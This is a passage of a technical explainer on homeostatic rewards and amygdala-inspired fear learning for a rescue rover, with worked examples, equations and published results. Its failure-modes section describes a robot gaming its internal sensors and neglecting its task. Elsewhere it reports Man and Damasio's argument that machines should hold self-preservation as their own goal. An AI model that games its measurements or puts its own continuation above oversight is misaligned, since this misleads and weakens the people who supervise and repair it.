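With n = 4, m = 2 and the battery as the only need, the drive D is the square of the charge's deviation from its set point of 0.8. At a charge of 0.3, the deviation is 0.5 and D = 0.5² = 0.25. Adding 0.1 of charge lowers D to 0.4² = 0.16, so the reward is 0.09. At a charge of 0.6, the same increase lowers D from 0.04 to 0.01, so the reward is only 0.03. At 0.8, it raises D from 0 to 0.01, so the reward is −0.01 and the rover learns to unplug. The designer doesn't need a separate rule to make charging matter more when the battery is low.

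The exponents n and m determine how the reward for meeting a need depends on the robot's current deficits. If n and m are equal, the drive from a single need is just the deviation, and 0.1 of charge earns a reward of 0.1 however empty the battery is. Making n larger than m makes a top-up worth more to a depleted rover. Making m larger than 1 lets one need change the value of satisfying another. Keramati and Gutkin therefore require n > m > 1. Yoshida and colleagues swap the two letters, so anyone copying the formula should check which exponent is which. Keramati and Gutkin's 2014 paper also describes m = n = 1 as Euclidean distance, but that setting adds up the deviations, and Euclidean distance needs m = n = 2.

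The same curve makes the rover cautious. Suppose its charge is 0.3 and it can choose between two chargers. One always adds 0.1, while the other adds 0.2 half the time and nothing the other half. Both add the same amount on average, but the reliable charger is worth 0.09 and the unreliable one averages 0.08. In a simulation by Keramati and Gutkin, agents that could stay in either of two compartments with the same average energy supply learned to prefer the one with the less variable supply.

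### Why the rover doesn't starve itself

The rover gains no extra reward by running its battery down before charging, even though charging brings more reward when the battery is low, because a rise in the drive subtracts as much reward as the later fall adds back. Suppose the rover has two steps to get from a charge of 0.3 to 0.6. If it charges at once and then waits, it receives rewards of 0.21 and then 0. If it first drains the battery to 0.1, where D = 0.49, and then charges to 0.6, it receives −0.24 and then 0.45, which also add up to 0.21.

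Discounting breaks the tie. If a reward one step later counts for 0.9 as much, charging at once is still worth 0.21, but draining the battery first is worth only 0.165. Keramati and Gutkin prove the general result, which follows from a little algebra. Over a long run,

total discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive

where D₀ is the drive at the start and γ is the discount factor. The rover can't change D₀, so it can only earn more by keeping the drive low. If γ is 1, the bracket is zero, and the drive along the way stops counting. A route that almost destroys the rover is then worth as much as a safe one that ends in the same state. A designer who rewards falls in the drive but forgets to penalise rises makes things worse still, since the rover could then profit from draining and recharging its battery all day.

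Because the program adds up future rewards, it can also act before a need arises. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which animals received a signal each day before an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, their temperature dropped less and less as they learned to compensate. On the ninth day they got the signal without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. Simulated agents with the homeostatic reward learned the same response. A rover could likewise learn to let its motor cool before a doorway that always leads to a steep ramp.

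Learning is less reliable near the limits. In another simulation, an agent started 30 units from its set point and moved one unit at a time. In a million trials it never strayed more than 40 units away, because it usually stepped back before going far and learned from each small punishment. But among 100,000 agents, the furthest reached 61 units, so a limit of 50 would have killed at least one. And a rover halfway up a ramp can't always turn back, so a fixed circuit should cut the motor at 96 °C whatever the program has learned.

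### When two needs compete

Suppose the motor is now at 0.8 on its scale (84 °C), 0.5 above its set point, and the battery is still at 0.3. The drive is the square root of 0.5⁴ + 0.5⁴, or about 0.354. Adding 0.1 of charge lowers it to about 0.297, so the top-up is worth 0.057, down from 0.09 when the motor was cool. The hot motor has made charging less attractive, even though the battery is just as empty as before.

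Animals show the same effect. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and that a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

The rover's options usually affect both variables. Suppose a short trip to a charger adds 0.1 of charge but warms the motor by 0.1, while a rest cools the motor by 0.1 and uses 0.02 of charge. The trip is worth −0.040 and the rest is worth 0.039, so the rover rests. After two rests, the motor's temperature is down to 0.6 and the charge to 0.26. The trip is now worth 0.054 and another rest is worth −0.011, so the rover goes to the charger. It switches at a sensible moment without needing an explicit rule for when to stop resting.

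This calculation covers only the next step, but a trained program can accept a temporary loss. Yoshida and colleagues compare this to a fever, in which the body lets its temperature rise to fight an infection.

A single total still doesn't show which need is responsible for it. Yoshida and colleagues describe an alternative by Zack Dulberg and colleagues, who gave each need its own learner and let the learners compete to choose the next action. This was more efficient in complex environments. It also makes the rover easier to inspect, because an engineer can see which learner won.

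### Tests with two resources

Cañamero's Gridland agents had simulated hormones, which affected the whole agent or only particular parts, and motivations that arose from their internal variables. Their basic emotions followed functions listed by the psychologist Nico Frijda: signalling that an event matters to the agent, detecting difficulty in dealing with it, and resetting the agent's priorities. In Frijda's scheme, anger serves to block interference from the environment. But too much anger made agents injure themselves, so an emotion meant to protect the internal variables could push them further from their set points. Cañamero acknowledges that the model's complexity makes it hard to trace behaviour to any one mechanism.

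A two-resource test is much easier to interpret. The robot has two needs and two resources, and it has to switch between them in time to survive. Cañamero's group built one with Lego robots in a walled arena, where light and dark patches on the floor served as the resources. A robot could detect a patch only while on top of it. The group measured how intense each need became and how close the robot was to "death", which happened when a variable left its limits.

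A robot survived easily on its own. When the experimenters added a second, identical robot, both died easily, for two main reasons. Sometimes one robot blocked a patch that the other needed. At other times, a robot kept consuming the resource it needed less because it was there, and ran out of the one it needed more.

The group added a simulated hormone, a kind of broadcast signal, that changed what a robot perceived when its need was high, but didn't add any new behaviours. If the robot was close to death, the less useful patches became less noticeable, so it often drove past them. If it still had strength to spare, it ignored its bumper and pushed the other robot out of the way. Survival improved greatly. But a robot stuck in a corner sometimes kept pushing the wall until it died, which Cañamero compares to misdirected anger.

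The group then turned one robot into a predator and gave the other a third need, to avoid damage and heal in a nest. The controller that had coped with two needs failed, because the prey could rarely escape a predator that moved at the same speed. A faster prey still suffered frequent damage and interruptions. A second hormone helped by making the prey act, before the predator arrived, as if it were already damaged. A designer who adds a need to a working robot should therefore repeat all the earlier tests.

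The group's experiments on simulated pleasure were also two-resource tests. A humanoid Nao robot had to maintain its energy and hydration by finding coloured balls. The experimenters varied how plentiful and accessible each resource was, and measured the robot's internal variables and visible behaviour. Maximising pleasure improved the robot's condition in some easy environments, so the constant, moderate level wasn't always best. A test in one arena is therefore weak evidence of how a rover will cope in a different building.

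Berto, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Goal-based Movement via Motivational-based Models in Cognitive Mobile Robots*, also varied metabolism, simulating a robot that needed only energy and used it at one of three rates. The robot had to learn how much energy and pleasure each spot provided. Adding pleasure to the reward mainly changed the behaviour of robots that used energy slowly. When survival was at risk, the robot ignored pleasure. In earlier work with several needs, the same group found that robots making short-term decisions favoured one need, while those making long-term decisions balanced them.

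### Learning to regulate in 2025 and 2026

Homeostatic learning now handles much harder tasks than choosing between two patches. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2021) compared several ways of calculating the reward and found that the change in drive worked best. Its agents also learned adaptive behaviour from low-level motor control upwards. The 2025 review by Yoshida and colleagues describes agents that learn from camera images and control their movements continuously. In one simulation, an agent learned to move its whole body simply because it had to reach food. The review cites Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi (2024) as evidence that the method can work in real-world systems.

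*Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025) simulated foragers whose internal variables ran down. The foragers minimised a combination of deviations from the set points and the effort of moving. When resources were sparse, they began to plan ahead. A rover that has to cross a long stretch without a charger would also need to plan ahead, and would probably have to charge above its usual set point before leaving.

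*Biomimetic self-regulation in intrinsically motivated robots* models its simulated agent on a desert lizard. The agent regulates its temperature by moving to suitable places, and balances this against energy, hydration, security and mating. It was more efficient than a control agent that couldn't sense its internal state. This is a fairly weak test, since an agent that can't tell when it is thirsty will drink at the wrong times. A scheduler with the same internal sensors would be a much stronger baseline.

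*Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes using estimates of internal state both as the main source of reward and as a control parameter. A low battery would then make charging more rewarding and also change how the rover chooses its actions. Predictive accounts of interoception start from a different objective, but the paper treats them as complementary to this approach.

### Soft bodies with something at stake

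All these robots have needs because a designer wrote them in. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) call for a closer connection between a machine and its needs. Researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and Man and Damasio ask whose goals these are. They argue that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have self-preservation as a goal of its own, as living things do.

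In a passage quoted by Nerdist, Man and Damasio propose to start by "introducing vulnerability" into a robot, whereas engineers usually protect robots with armour. They draw on soft robotics, including self-repairing materials and stretchable electronic skins that can detect and locate damage. A rover with such a skin could detect a small cut from broken glass and back away, whereas a rigid rover might not detect the damage until a cable failed. The robot would also have to combine signals from different senses to connect what it saw with what was happening to its body.

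Man and Damasio expect such machines to have equivalents of feeling, to work better across a range of environments, and to help researchers study consciousness. The claim that they will work better is the easiest to test. Man and Damasio are careful about the claim that they will have equivalents of feeling. They allow that robots might benefit from acting as if they had feelings even if they never had a full inner experience.

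Man and Damasio later tested part of the idea with Hartmut Neven of Google, using a program without a body. In *Need is All You Need* (Man, Damasio and Neven, 2022), a neural network learned to recognise handwritten digits. Digits from 0 to 4 could lower the network's own learning rate, and digits from 5 to 9 could raise it. At regular intervals, the network simulated its accuracy on recent images with and without the change, and applied the change only if it improved accuracy. Meanwhile, the experimenters kept swapping the labels of two randomly chosen digits, so that some of what the network had learned became wrong.

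With few or no swaps, the homeostatic network was slightly less accurate than one with a fixed learning rate. With a swap after every 100 digits, the fixed-rate network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the homeostatic one kept improving. It also adapted when calm and changeable periods alternated, though it tended to keep its learning rate high after a changeable period ended. A rover could face a similar problem if tapping meant a survivor in one building and loose pipes in the next.

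The experiment shows that an adjustable learning rate helps when the world keeps changing, but it is weaker evidence that vulnerability helps. Man and colleagues compared their network with one whose learning rate was fixed and one whose rate changed randomly, but not with one that ran the same simulation and could freely raise or lower its rate. Also, in their published pseudocode, a digit's effect depends on the label the network predicts, not the true label. If the network mistakes a 9 for a 0, it gets the effect of a 0, so a mistake never has an unexpected effect on the learning rate.

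### Is a battery reading a need?

The main objection to homeostatic robots is that a number in memory isn't a need. Man and colleagues make a version of this objection themselves, complaining that earlier systems maintained arbitrary values labelled "homeostatic". The Nao robot's hydration is a clear example, because the robot contains no water, and when the hydration value reaches its limit, the only consequence is that the experimenters count the robot as dead.

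The rover's battery is different because losing charge impairs the rover. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) defines vulnerability as an agent's internal state affecting its ability to regulate that state. As the rover's battery runs down, its motors weaken and it has more trouble reaching a charger. Heat also makes the rover vulnerable if a hot motor delivers less power and the rover needs that power to leave a hot room. A designer can test any proposed need by asking what the robot physically loses when that need goes unmet.

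A critic can accept all this and still object that negative feedback doesn't give a robot a stake in what it regulates. *Situating homeostasis in organisms* (Bechtel and Bich, 2024) describes how the physiologists Claude Bernard and Walter Cannon understood regulation broadly, and how the cyberneticists later narrowed it to negative feedback. A thermostat has negative feedback, but it has no stake in the room's temperature. An organism uses food to rebuild the body it needs to find more food. If it starves, it can't be restarted, whereas a rover with a flat battery remains intact and can be charged a week later.

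This is a good reason not to describe a low battery as suffering. It matters less to an engineer who wants the rover to set sensible priorities, since the formula works whether or not the rover is alive. A closer imitation of life could be a disadvantage, because a rescue team wants a machine it can switch off and repair. Whether vulnerability could lead a machine to care about others is a separate question.

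### How regulation goes wrong

Dithering is switching between needs so often that the robot satisfies none of them. Suppose the rover heads for its charger whenever its charge is below 0.3 and goes back to searching whenever it is above. It uses 0.008 of charge a minute, and the search area is five minutes away. The rover charges to 0.31, leaves, drops to 0.30 after 75 seconds and turns back, so it never reaches the search area.

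The logs show many short bouts of activity, a lot of driving, and a charge that hovers around one value. The usual solution is to use two thresholds, so that the rover goes to charge at 0.3 but doesn't leave until 0.8. Kismet's bonus for the active emotion works in much the same way. If a robot consumes whatever is nearby, as the Lego robots did, the logs instead show the less urgent variable staying close to its set point while the urgent one keeps falling.

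Neglect of the task is harder to notice because the internal variables look excellent. A rover at its charger with a cool motor and a charge of 0.8 has a drive of zero. A ten-minute search would use 0.08 of charge and earn a reward of −0.0064, so a rover rewarded only for meeting its needs will stay where it is. The designer can make searching a need too, by adding a third variable that measures how much of the building the rover has searched recently. Suppose this variable has a set point of 1 and a current value of 0.5. If a search raises it by 0.2, the trip earns about 0.16, so the rover goes. If the battery is at 0.3, the same trip earns only 0.005, compared with 0.057 for adding 0.1 of charge, so the rover charges first.

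A rover with a search drive stops once it has searched enough, even if it can hear somebody tapping. A separate reward for finding people, which never runs out, avoids this, but if it is too large the rover will search until its battery dies. Engineers should therefore plot the area searched and the people found next to the internal variables, since a rover whose needs are always perfectly satisfied is probably not doing much work.

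The third failure is sensor gaming, where the robot learns to improve its internal sensor's reading without improving the state the sensor measures. Animals can fail in a similar way. The eLife reviewers of Keramati and Gutkin's paper objected that overeating and drug use don't look like homeostasis. The paper explains overeating partly by the brain estimating the value of food from its taste, before digestion has any effect. Saccharin is therefore rewarding although it contains no energy. Keramati and Gutkin note that their proof holds only if such estimates are unbiased.

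A rover that estimates its charge from the battery's voltage gets a biased estimate, because the voltage recovers a little whenever the motors stop. The program may then wrongly learn that standing still charges the battery. Readings from a temperature sensor on the motor's casing can be misleading in a similar way, because a puddle can cool the casing while the windings inside are still dangerously hot.

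Gaming appears in the logs as an improvement with no physical cause, such as a charge reading that rises when no current is flowing into the battery. To catch it, the rover needs a second measurement that works differently, such as a running count of the current entering and leaving the battery. This measurement is best kept out of the reward, because a program rewarded for it may learn to game it too.

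## Building a circuit that learns what to fear

A homeostatic reward penalises the rover only after something has gone wrong. If a burst of steam overheats the motor, the penalty comes too late to prevent the damage. Animals avoid harm by learning which signals come before it. Neuroscientists have studied this kind of learning in rats for decades, and a few equations can describe its main features.

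### Fear conditioning in the rat

In a typical experiment, a rat hears a tone and then gets a mild electric shock to its feet. The tone means nothing to the rat at first, but after a few pairings the rat freezes when it hears the tone, even if no shock comes. Psychologists call this fear conditioning. *Emotion and Learning* (Morén, 2002) cites an experiment in which four pairings were enough to make rats freeze at a sound.

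If the tone then sounds repeatedly without the shock, the rat gradually stops freezing, which psychologists call extinction. The rat hasn't simply forgotten, though, because it relearns the fear faster than it first learned it, and faster still after several cycles. Another effect is blocking. If a rat already fears a tone, and the experimenter adds a light and shocks the rat after both, the rat learns very little about the light because the tone already predicts the shock.

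### Fast and slow routes to the amygdala

LeDoux worked out much of the anatomy by damaging one stage of the rat's auditory pathway at a time. Rats without an auditory cortex could still learn to fear a simple tone, but rats without an auditory thalamus could not. He concluded that the direct route from the thalamus to the amygdala is enough for this kind of learning. In the rat, the direct route takes about 12 milliseconds and the cortical route almost twice as long. According to his dual-route hypothesis, the direct route gives a crude early warning that starts a defensive response, which the cortical route then confirms or cancels. A rover could copy this with a loudness detector that stops the motors at any sudden hiss and a slower sound classifier that checks whether the hiss was steam.

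The direct route may be less crude than this suggests. Morén describes a computer model by Jorge Armony, LeDoux and colleagues, which predicted that removing the auditory cortex would not make a rat's fear spread to a wider range of tones. A later experiment confirmed this. The thalamus must therefore carry a fair amount of detail about simple tones, because if the cortex supplied that detail, removing it should have made the fear less precise.

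Critics also doubt that the direct route matters much in primates, which rely heavily on vision and have a large, fast visual cortex. Pessoa and Ralph Adolphs argued in 2010 that information about a threat reaches the amygdala by many routes, most of them through the cortex. Studies using electrodes inside the amygdala of patients awaiting epilepsy surgery have found different response times. Pierre Krolak-Salmon and colleagues reported in 2004 that the response to fearful faces began to differ from other responses at about 200 milliseconds, which leaves plenty of time for the signal to pass through the cortex. Constantino Méndez-Bértolo and colleagues reported in 2016 that the difference began at 74 milliseconds, well before the visual cortex distinguished fearful faces from others.

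A response at 74 milliseconds doesn't prove that the signal bypassed the cortex, because some cells in a monkey's visual cortex respond within 50. Méndez-Bértolo's group also found no such early response to photographs of arousing scenes, which is odd if the route is a general alarm. Cinca-Tomás and colleagues recorded an even faster response to scream-like voices, but it didn't differ between the threatening voice and the safe one. The evidence for a fast route is good in rats, but in people it supports only a fast response to some stimuli and doesn't yet show that this response changes what they do.

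A robot builder doesn't have to wait for the answer, because whether two routes make sense in a robot depends on how long its own software takes. Morén gives fault tolerance as a second reason for a direct connection, because some emotional learning can continue when part of the sensory cortex is damaged. Similarly, the rover's loudness detector would still work if its sound classifier crashed.

### One set of weights for fear and another for calm

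Morén and Balkenius (2000), in *A computational model of emotional learning in the amygdala*, turned this circuit into a small learning program. The equations here follow Morén's later revision. The program has two parts, named after the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex. Both receive a set of signals S, such as the loudness of a hiss, and a reinforcement R, the strength of the harm or benefit that follows. For the rover, R could come from a heat sensor on its casing.

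The amygdala part multiplies each signal by a weight V:

A = S × V

It then changes each weight according to how far the reinforcement exceeded the prediction:

change in V = α × S × [R − sum of all A]₊

Here α is the learning rate, and the brackets with a plus sign mean that any negative value becomes zero, so the weight can rise but never fall. Without the plus sign, the rule would closely resemble the Rescorla–Wagner model, a standard account of conditioning from 1972 in which animals learn in proportion to how wrong their prediction was. Morén prevented the weights from falling because some studies suggest that conditioning in the amygdala is very hard to reverse. This makes evolutionary sense, since an animal that keeps checking whether a predator is still dangerous risks being killed.

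The orbitofrontal part has its own weights, W, which learn to cancel the amygdala's response when it is too strong:

O = S × W

change in W = β × S × R₀

The learning rate β is higher than α, and R₀ is an internal error signal that Morén defines in two ways:

- If there is reinforcement, R₀ = [sum of A − R]₊ − sum of O. The inhibition moves towards the amount by which the amygdala overestimates the reinforcement.
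- If there is none, R₀ = [sum of A − sum of O]₊. The inhibition grows until it cancels the amygdala's response completely.

The output of the whole circuit is the difference between the two parts:

E = sum of A − sum of O

These weights, unlike the amygdala's, can go down as well as up, so the rover can become calm about a sound and later lose that calm.

### A hiss before the steam

Suppose the rover hears a hiss at full strength (S = 1) and a burst of steam follows (R = 1). With all weights starting at zero and Morén's learning rates of 0.2 for V and 0.4 for W, the first pairing raises V by 0.2 × (1 − 0) = 0.2. The second adds 0.2 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.16, and the third adds 0.128, which brings V to 0.488. W stays at zero because the amygdala's output never exceeds R. Morén's simulations start V at 0.1, which would give 0.539 after three pairings.

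The rover then hears three hisses with no steam, followed by three more with steam.

| Event | V (amygdala) | W (orbitofrontal) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiss and steam, 1st | 0.200 | 0 | 0.200 |
| Hiss and steam, 2nd | 0.360 | 0 | 0.360 |
| Hiss and steam, 3rd | 0.488 | 0 | 0.488 |
| Hiss alone, 1st | 0.488 | 0.195 | 0.293 |
| Hiss alone, 2nd | 0.488 | 0.312 | 0.176 |
| Hiss alone, 3rd | 0.488 | 0.383 | 0.105 |
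| Hiss and steam again, 1st | 0.590 | 0.230 | 0.361 |
| Hiss and steam again, 2nd | 0.672 | 0.138 | 0.535 |
| Hiss and steam again, 3rd | 0.738 | 0.083 | 0.655 |

After three harmless hisses, the rover's fear output has fallen to 0.105, but its amygdala weight hasn't changed. When the steam returns, one pairing raises the output to 0.361, which took two pairings the first time, and a second pairing raises it past the original peak. Part of this speed comes from starting at 0.105 instead of zero. But a learner with one ordinary weight and the same learning rate of 0.2 would reach only 0.284 after one pairing from the same starting point. The circuit relearns faster because it kept its amygdala weight and because each pairing shrinks the inhibition suppressing the output by 40%.

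The permanent weight doesn't make the robot too fearful in the long run. Suppose steam follows only one hiss in ten. V still climbs to 1 eventually, because each burst raises it and nothing lowers it. W rises after harmless hisses and drops after bursts, averaging 0.9, so the output averages 0.1, the same as the actual risk. In effect, V stores the worst outcome a hiss has ever led to, and W reflects how often that outcome fails to follow. If a rover had become completely calm, its output would jump to 0.4 after a single burst, then fall to 0.24 and 0.144 over the next two harmless hisses.

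If an engineer disconnects the orbitofrontal part, the rover can still learn to fear the hiss but can never stop fearing it. Morén considers this consistent with observations of patients with frontal lobe damage.

The model treats each signal as a single instant, so it wouldn't pair a hiss with steam that comes two seconds later. Before using the model, a builder has to give the rover a short memory that holds each sound for a few seconds, and use that memory as S.

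### When several signals arrive together

The amygdala's rule compares the reinforcement with the sum of all its predictions, which produces blocking. Once the hiss has a weight of 1, the error is zero, so a vibration that always accompanies the hiss gains no weight. Blocking keeps the rover from fearing everything present when it was hurt. It also removes a useful backup, since a rover whose microphone fails will ignore the vibration.

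A signal can also come to mean safety. Morén ran a simulation in which one signal predicted reinforcement when it came alone, but not when a second signal accompanied it. The second signal acquired a large inhibitory weight. When he presented it with a third signal that had always predicted reinforcement, the model responded only weakly. In the same way, the rover could learn that a hiss is harmless when a green lamp on the valve is lit. But the lamp would also suppress its alarm at creaking masonry, which has nothing to do with the valve. This happens because the model has only one output. Morén acknowledges that this isn't realistic, and suggests a version with several outputs that the orbitofrontal part could inhibit separately.

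The model also can't learn that two things are dangerous only in combination. A gas leak or a spark alone may not hurt the rover, but together they could destroy it. Since the output is a sum, two signals that each produce zero fear will also produce zero together. Morén shows that the model can appear to learn such a combination if the experimenter presents the signals in a certain order, because the inhibition goes up and down between trials. He deals with the problem properly by adding a model of the hippocampus, a structure involved in memory for places and situations, to supply information about context.

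### Turning the circuit into a controller

Caro Lucas, Danial Shahmirzadi and Nima Sheikholeslami adapted the model for control engineering in 2004. They called the result BELBIC, short for Brain Emotional Learning Based Intelligent Controller. It outputs a command to a machine, such as the voltage for a motor, instead of the original model's evaluation of how good or bad things look.

The designer has to supply the two inputs. The sensory signal usually comes from the machine's measured output or from the error, the gap between what the machine is doing and what it should be doing. The reward signal is normally a weighted combination of quantities the designer cares about, such as the error and the effort spent correcting it. *A novel controller for a power system based BELBIC* treats the controller's five adjustable gains as an advantage because they give the designer a lot of freedom,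 but choosing them means trading off overshoot against speed of response.

Researchers usually compare the circuit with a PID controller, which sets its command from the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Shahmirzadi (2005), in *Computational Modeling of the Brain Limbic System*, compared the two in simulations of a submarine, a single-joint robot arm and a gas turbine generator, and repeated some of the tests with a disturbance. For a lorry that had to avoid rolling over, the comparison was with sliding-mode control, which pushes a system hard towards a chosen path whenever it strays. Masoudinejad, Khorsandi and colleagues, in *Real-Time Level Plant Control Using Improved BELBIC*, applied a modified version of the circuit to a level-control plant.

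Published comparisons tend to favour BELBIC, but they are hard to interpret. A PID controller's performance depends heavily on its tuning, and researchers introducing a new controller have more reason to tune their own. BELBIC's stability is also harder to guarantee. An engineer with a well-understood machine can usually tune a PID controller by standard methods and check its stability in advance. In a thesis on BELBIC, Shahmirzadi mapped which starting conditions led a simulated system to settle down and which led to instability, and examined how the boundary depended on the learning rates and gains. The thesis lists a systematic design procedure as a subject for future research.

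The designer's choice of reward can already determine what the emotional circuit learns. Suppose BELBIC runs the rover's cooling fan. The error e is how far the motor's temperature is above its set point, and the designer makes the sensory signal 5e and the reward 3e. The amygdala part keeps learning until its prediction equals the reward, which happens when its weight V is 0.6. From then on, the fan command is 0.6 × 5e = 3e. This is ordinary proportional control with a gain of 3, which the designer could have programmed from the start.

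The result is general. In the equations above, learning stops when the output equals R, so the "reward" is a target for the command. By contrast, a shock to an animal doesn't specify how hard its muscles should contract. The circuit can still be useful if the reward includes something missing from the sensory signal, such as the fan's power consumption, because the weights will then shift as conditions change. BELBIC is therefore an adaptive controller whose structure comes from a theory of emotion. It doesn't have an artificial emotion in the functional sense, because it adjusts a single command and doesn't affect what the machine attends to or how it sets its priorities.

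### An arm that dodges before it plans

*Brain-Inspired Multi-Pathway Motion Decision-Making for Obstacle Avoidance of Humanoid Arms* (Liu and Chen, 2026) used an amygdala-like network in a role closer to the one the amygdala has in an animal. A simulated arm with six joints had to reach a target without hitting two fixed obstacles and one moving one. The slow pathway is a planner that grows a tree of possible arm positions, searches it for a clear path and updates its plan every 200 milliseconds. The fast pathway is a neural network, trained beforehand by reinforcement learning, that can produce a dodging movement every 50 milliseconds.

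A third network, EmoNet, decides how much influence each pathway has. Its layers take their names from parts of the amygdala, and its connections are either excitatory or inhibitory, as in models of the real structure. It receives the arm's position and speed, the moving obstacle's position and speed, and a signal that reports any collision. Its output is a single number, which works as follows:

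- Below −0.5, the planner works alone.
- Between −0.5 and 0.5, the planner increasingly tries positions that the fast pathway would choose, and concentrates on the part of the path close to the arm.
- Above 0.5, the fast pathway takes over.

The output also keeps part of its previous value, so the alarm fades gradually. The paper is inconsistent about whether a small smoothing coefficient makes the alarm change slowly or quickly, so anyone copying the circuit should check the coefficient.

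Liu and Chen ran each method 100 times and counted a run as successful if the arm reached the target within ten seconds without a collision. They also tested a version that had both pathways but no EmoNet and switched abruptly between them according to the distance to the obstacle.

| Method | Success | Average time | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pathways with EmoNet | 92% | 4.17 s | 0.67 m |
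| Both pathways, abrupt switch | 91% | 5.42 s | 0.82 m |
| Improved planner alone | 88% | 6.11 s | 0.58 m |
| Original planner alone | 82% | 7.04 s | 0.73 m |
| Reinforcement learning (SAC) | 45% | 5.03 s | 1.24 m |
| Reinforcement learning (TD3) | 25% | 4.75 s | 1.98 m |
| Reinforcement learning (DDPG) | 18% | 5.31 s | 2.04 m |

The combination clearly beats the learned reflexes. Its lead of four percentage points over the better planner is much less certain, because with 100 runs each, a gap that size would arise by chance about one time in three. The evidence that it saves time is stronger. The planner on its own tended to wait in front of the moving obstacle until it had passed, whereas the combined system dodged and carried on, though with jerkier movements. None of the combined system's failures came from a collision, and most occurred because the arm kept alternating between dodging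 and reaching until time ran out.

EmoNet itself added only one percentage point to the success rate, but it cut the average time by 1.25 seconds, or 23%. The arm returned to its path more directly with EmoNet than with the abrupt switch, which tended to send it back to the point where it had started dodging.

This comparison removed both the network and the gradual blending of the pathways, so it doesn't show that an amygdala-like network was necessary. Liu and Chen trained EmoNet to reproduce a target they had written themselves, so, as with BELBIC, the designers decided how alarming each situation should be. The target is a simple function of the distance to the obstacle, plus an increase for a collision. It reaches the takeover level of 0.5 when the obstacle is 10 cm away, and the lower threshold of −0.5 at about 48 cm. The most informative comparison would have been to feed this formula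 straight into the same blending mechanism, without the network.

EmoNet still deserves to be called an artificial emotion more than BELBIC does. Its output changes which action the arm takes and where the planner searches, and it lasts beyond the moment that caused it. But EmoNet learned what to fear before the tests began, while Morén and Balkenius's circuit can keep learning as the robot works. All the results also come from simulation. In a harder test, with two balls thrown at the arm in succession, the success rate was 85%. Failures usually happened because dodging the first ball left the arm badly placed to avoid the second.

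### Fear that spreads too far

A useful fear must extend to things that resemble the original danger, since no two hisses sound exactly alike. It is overgeneralised when it also extends to harmless things. Suppose the hiss of steam has two components, a rushing noise and a high whistle, and each is a separate signal with S = 1. After three bursts of steam, each component has a weight of 0.392, and the rover's response to both together is 0.784. A rescuer then switches on a compressed-air tool, which makes the same rushing noise with a low hum. The rover has never heard the tool, but it responds at 0.392, half as strongly as it does to steam.

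If nothing bad happens, the orbitofrontal part adds 0.4 × 0.392 = 0.157 of inhibition each to the rushing noise and the hum, and the response to the tool drops to 0.078. But the rushing noise is also part of the steam's hiss, so the response to steam drops too, from 0.784 to 0.627. The model needs more experience of both sounds to separate them. Morén showed that it can do this when the two sounds alternate, one with reinforcement and one without. It can also reverse what it has learned, and later reversals are slightly faster than the first.

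An early version of the model tended to overgeneralise because it included LeDoux's direct route as one extra input, equal to the strongest of all the signals present. Every loud sound activates an input like this, so if the input acquires a weight from the steam, the rover will react to every loud sound. Morén eventually removed the input because it interfered too much with normal learning. If a rover has a fast route, that route should therefore carry something more specific than overall loudness, such as the energy in a few frequency bands.

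Another solution is steady background inhibition, which controls how far fear generalises in a network model of the central amygdala (Angelhuber, 2016). The simplest version for a rover is to subtract a fixed amount from every response. Subtracting 0.4 would leave 0.384 for the steam and nothing for the tool. But the rover would also ignore a real danger it had met only once or twice.

Liu and Chen found a similar trade-off when they varied the level at which the fast pathway took over. When the level was too low, the arm dodged unnecessarily, took longer paths and succeeded less often, and when it was too high, the arm reacted too late.

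### Fear that doesn't go away

Some people remain afraid long after a danger has passed, as in post-traumatic stress disorder. In the Morén–Balkenius model, this happens if the orbitofrontal part is damaged or learns too slowly. It can also happen in a healthy circuit if the inhibition depends on where the animal is. Rats that have stopped freezing at a tone in one cage often start again when they hear it in another. If the rover's inhibition of 0.383 applied only in the building where the rover learned it, its response to a hiss in the next building would return to 0.488. That is probably a sensible default, because a hiss that was harmless in one building could be steam in another.

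Avoidance creates a more awkward problem. Suppose the rover retreats whenever it hears a hiss, and so avoids the steam. Its heat sensor registers nothing, so R is zero, and the circuit updates as if the hiss had been harmless. After three escapes, the rover's fear has fallen from 0.488 to 0.105, and the next time it may stay and get scalded. The designer could prevent this by switching off learning whenever the rover retreats, but then a rover that has learned to fear a harmless hiss will retreat every time and never unlearn the fear.

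Both failures occur because R measures whether the steam hit the rover, but the rover needs to learn whether there was any steam. A thermal camera can detect a jet from several metres away. If the designer derives R from the camera as well as the heat sensor, the rover can retreat, look back and learn correctly whether or not the steam came. The designer should also limit how far the rover retreats so that it stays close enough to look.

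## Broadcasting an internal state through the controller

The fear circuit gives the rover a number for how alarming a hiss is. To work as an emotion, that number has to change how the rover drives, looks, chooses and learns, and the changes have to last about as long as the danger. Brains do much of this with neuromodulators. The few system-wide signals that Fellous suggests are a way to imitate them in software.

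### Diffuse release and local receptors

Most signals in the brain go from one neuron to particular others and end within milliseconds. Neuromodulators come from small groups of cells but reach much further. These groups contain thousands of neurons in rodents and tens of thousands in humans (Avery and Krichmar, 2017, *Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions*). The substantia nigra, a nucleus in the midbrain, has about 7,200 dopamine cells, each with around 370,000 synapses (Gros, 2010, *Cognition and Emotion*). That makes nearly 2.7 billion synapses, so the cells can't send each target a separate signal. Instead, the dopamine spreads through the surrounding tissue and affects every neuron there that has receptors for it.

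The message's effect depends on the receptors that receive it, and serotonin alone has seven major types of receptor. Dopamine's effect also depends on whether it arrives in a short burst (phasic release) or as a steady background level (tonic release). In the striatum, a deep region that helps select actions, bursts mainly act on D1 receptors, which make neurons more active, while the background level mainly acts on D2 receptors, which make them less active. According to Avery and Krichmar, this is reversed in the prefrontal cortex, where the background level acts on D1 receptors and bursts act on D2 receptors.

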